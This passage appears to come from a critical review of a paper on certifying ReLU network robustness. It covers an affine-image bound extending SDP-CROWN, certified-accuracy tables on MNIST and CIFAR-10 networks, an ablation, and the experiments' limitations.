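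The theorem gives a valid linear lower bound on the weighted sum of a layer's ReLU outputs for any choice of slopes. The multipliers τⱼ use the intervals, η uses SDP-CROWN's ellipsoid, and λ and l use the affine image. The term η + max γᵢ(M, l) replaces σ.

Chiu and colleagues derive the theorem from a semidefinite relaxation that writes ReLU(z) as ½(z + |z|), but it can also be checked with a short argument. Adding ½λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² for each neuron lets the verifier minimise over each neuron separately, which produces the terms in φⱼ and ẑⱼ. Subtracting the added terms afterwards lowers the bound by at most half of σ.

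Theorem 1 includes Theorem C.1, the 2025 bound for the intersection of an ellipsoid and a box, as a special case. If λⱼ = η/d_zⱼ² for every neuron, M vanishes and h becomes the offset of Theorem C.1. With the best multipliers, Theorem 1 is therefore never worse than Theorem C.1 for the same sets and slopes. This also limits how much mixed signs can loosen the bound. In the three-input example, the ellipsoid term recovers the exact value of 3.

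The 2 × 2 layer shows the possible gain from the extra freedom. Suppose we bound −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) over the image of the unit disc, using slopes of −½. The linear part is at least −1 there, and the minimum of the function is −2.

| Set used for the offset | Offset | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest box | −1.144 | −2.144 |
| Ball | −1.144 | −2.144 |
| SDP-CROWN's ellipse | −1.042 | −2.042 |
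| Ellipse and box (Theorem C.1) | −1.027 | −2.027 |
| Affine image (Theorem 1) | −1 | −2 |

The best multipliers are λ = (1, ⅓). They make M diagonal, so the Gershgorin condition is exact without scaling. The corresponding ellipse has semiaxes 1 and 1.73. It has a larger area than SDP-CROWN's ellipse, but it touches the true image in the direction (1, 1), where this function is smallest.

A thin image does not always give a tighter bound, though. For the two nearly identical neurons from earlier, z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂, the true minimum of ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁) over the unit disc is about −0.20. α-CROWN with the tightest intervals and Theorem 1 with the best slopes and multipliers both give −0.60. Every axis-aligned ellipse that is centred at zero and contains the image also contains the point where z₁ is at its maximum and z₂ is zero, although no input comes close to producing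 that point. The verifier has the exact image, but its family of linear bounds cannot use the relation between the two neurons at this ReLU.

### The backward pass and splitting into cases

Let Fₖ(c) be a lower bound on cᵀx over all outputs x of layer k. For the input ball it is F₀(c) = cᵀx̂ − ρ‖c‖₂. Each later layer follows the recursion

Fₖ(c) = max [Fₖ₋₁(Wᵀg) + bᵀg + h],

where the maximum runs over the slopes and multipliers of Theorem 1. As in α-CROWN, the verifier approaches this maximum by gradient steps and can stop early.

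The Gershgorin term is the only large computation this method adds to SDP-CROWN. A corollary covers inputs bounded in other norms, including a box. For a box, the sum of all the γᵢ replaces the largest γᵢ. The experiments use only Euclidean balls.

The method can also use branch-and-bound, which splits neurons into cases. In the example with two nearly identical neurons, one split on the sign of z₁ is enough. If z₁ is negative, the function is at least 0. If z₁ is positive, the function is at least z₂ − z₁ = −0.2x₂, so the bound is −0.2.

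Chiu and colleagues keep the search procedure of α,β-CROWN and replace only the bound it computes for each case. Each split adds one multiplier, and each new case starts from the values its parent case reached. They fix the affine-image multipliers and the scales after the first bound, so the verifier computes the most computationally demanding term only once per problem. This may loosen the bound in each case somewhat, but it lets the search examine more cases within its 150-second limit.

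### Results on networks without a norm penalty

The five networks come from earlier work by Salman and colleagues and by Dathathri and colleagues, and LipNaive certified nothing on them. Chiu and colleagues ran the stronger version of SDP-CROWN, which uses Theorem C.1. Times are averages per image.

| Network | ρ | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch-and-bound | PGD upper bound |
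|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 42% (8.4 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 33% (7.8 s) | 3.5% (147 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 25% (104 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 9% (8.0 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
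| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 13.5% (116 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

α-CROWN verifies at most 5% on any of these networks, and β-CROWN is always slightly behind BICCOS. Without splitting any cases, the affine-image method beats the best earlier verifier on every network, by 17 to 57.5 percentage points. With branch-and-bound, the lead grows to between 27 and 63.5 points.

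The largest gain is on MNIST CNN-small ADV, where the new method is also faster than SDP-CROWN. It may be faster because the verifier can stop working on an image once its bounds are positive, and most of these images are certified. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the new method takes about three times as long as SDP-CROWN.

On the MNIST network CNN-small ADV, the best result is 2 points below the PGD upper bound. The gap is 11.5 points on the other MNIST network, CNN-small NOR, and between 11 and 14.5 points on the three CIFAR-10 networks. Chiu and colleagues describe the results on both MNIST networks as close to saturation, but this is accurate only for CNN-small ADV.

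### Which change does the work

On the nine regularised networks from the 2025 paper, the new method uses the same propagated ball as SDP-CROWN, without the affine image, so the affine image cannot explain its gains there. The free slopes are the most likely source, but the intervals may also contribute, since Theorem 1 uses them and the basic version of SDP-CROWN does not.

| Regularised network | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch-and-bound | PGD upper bound |
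|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 81.5% | 84% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 49% | 51.5% | 54% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 49.5% | 52.5% | 58% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 42.5% | 45% | 45.5% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 43.5% | 47.5% | 51% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 45.5% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 50% |
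| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

Before branch-and-bound, the gain is 11.5 points on the MLP and between 2 and 4 points on the other eight networks. With branch-and-bound, every result is within 2 points of the PGD upper bound, and the average time per image is at most 14 seconds. At most four of the 200 images remain undecided on each network, so these benchmarks can no longer distinguish better verifiers.

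Chiu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the changes one at a time. They compared α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN with inherited slopes, SDP-CROWN with free slopes, the affine image with all scales fixed at 1, and the full method. For each method, they averaged the lower bounds on the margin over 20 images and nine rival classes, at a range of radii. On unregularised networks, each step in this order tightened the bound, and the new method's advantage over α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN grew with the radius. On regularised networks, the variants of the new method gave nearly the same bounds.

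So free slopes, the affine image and the scaling all contribute when the norms are large. However, the comparison measures average margins, and a tighter average does not necessarily mean more certified images. The comparison also does not show how much of the 57.5 points on MNIST CNN-small ADV comes from the affine image rather than the slopes.

### What the experiments leave untested

In experiments on unregularised networks, Chiu and colleagues impose the affine-image constraint only on the first layer. That layer contains about 65% of the hidden neurons in each of the five networks, and the constraint is exact there. At later layers, the previous layer's ellipsoid is already too large, so keeping its exact image may help much less. Their limitations section describes an implementation that uses each layer's own weight matrix and inherits the previous layer's error. They leave tighter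 sets built from several layers at once to future work.

The five networks are also small, each with two convolutional layers and fewer than 6,300 hidden neurons. Each starts with a 4 × 4 convolution, which suits the Gershgorin condition. ConvLarge, with about 65,000 neurons, appears only among the regularised networks, where the verifier does not use the affine image. The results therefore do not show how the constraint performs on a dense or much wider first layer. The method supports only ReLU networks so far.

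Three of the four authors also wrote the SDP-CROWN paper, and one of them, Huan Zhang, helped develop α-CROWN, β-CROWN and BICCOS. The team therefore knew the competing verifiers well, but it chose the networks and radii. The results table has no error bars. The abstract links to code, and the team promises in the checklist to release the full implementation on acceptance.

No independent test of the method appears to have been published yet. Other recent work on verification mostly concerns boxes. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports higher average certified accuracy than α,β-CROWN under box perturbations on networks trained for certified robustness. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the original SDP-CROWN as related work. For the five unregularised networks, the 2026 comparison includes no results for LipSDP, multi-norm zonotopes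 or a full semidefinite verifier, so the reported lead is over bound propagation methods and LipNaive.
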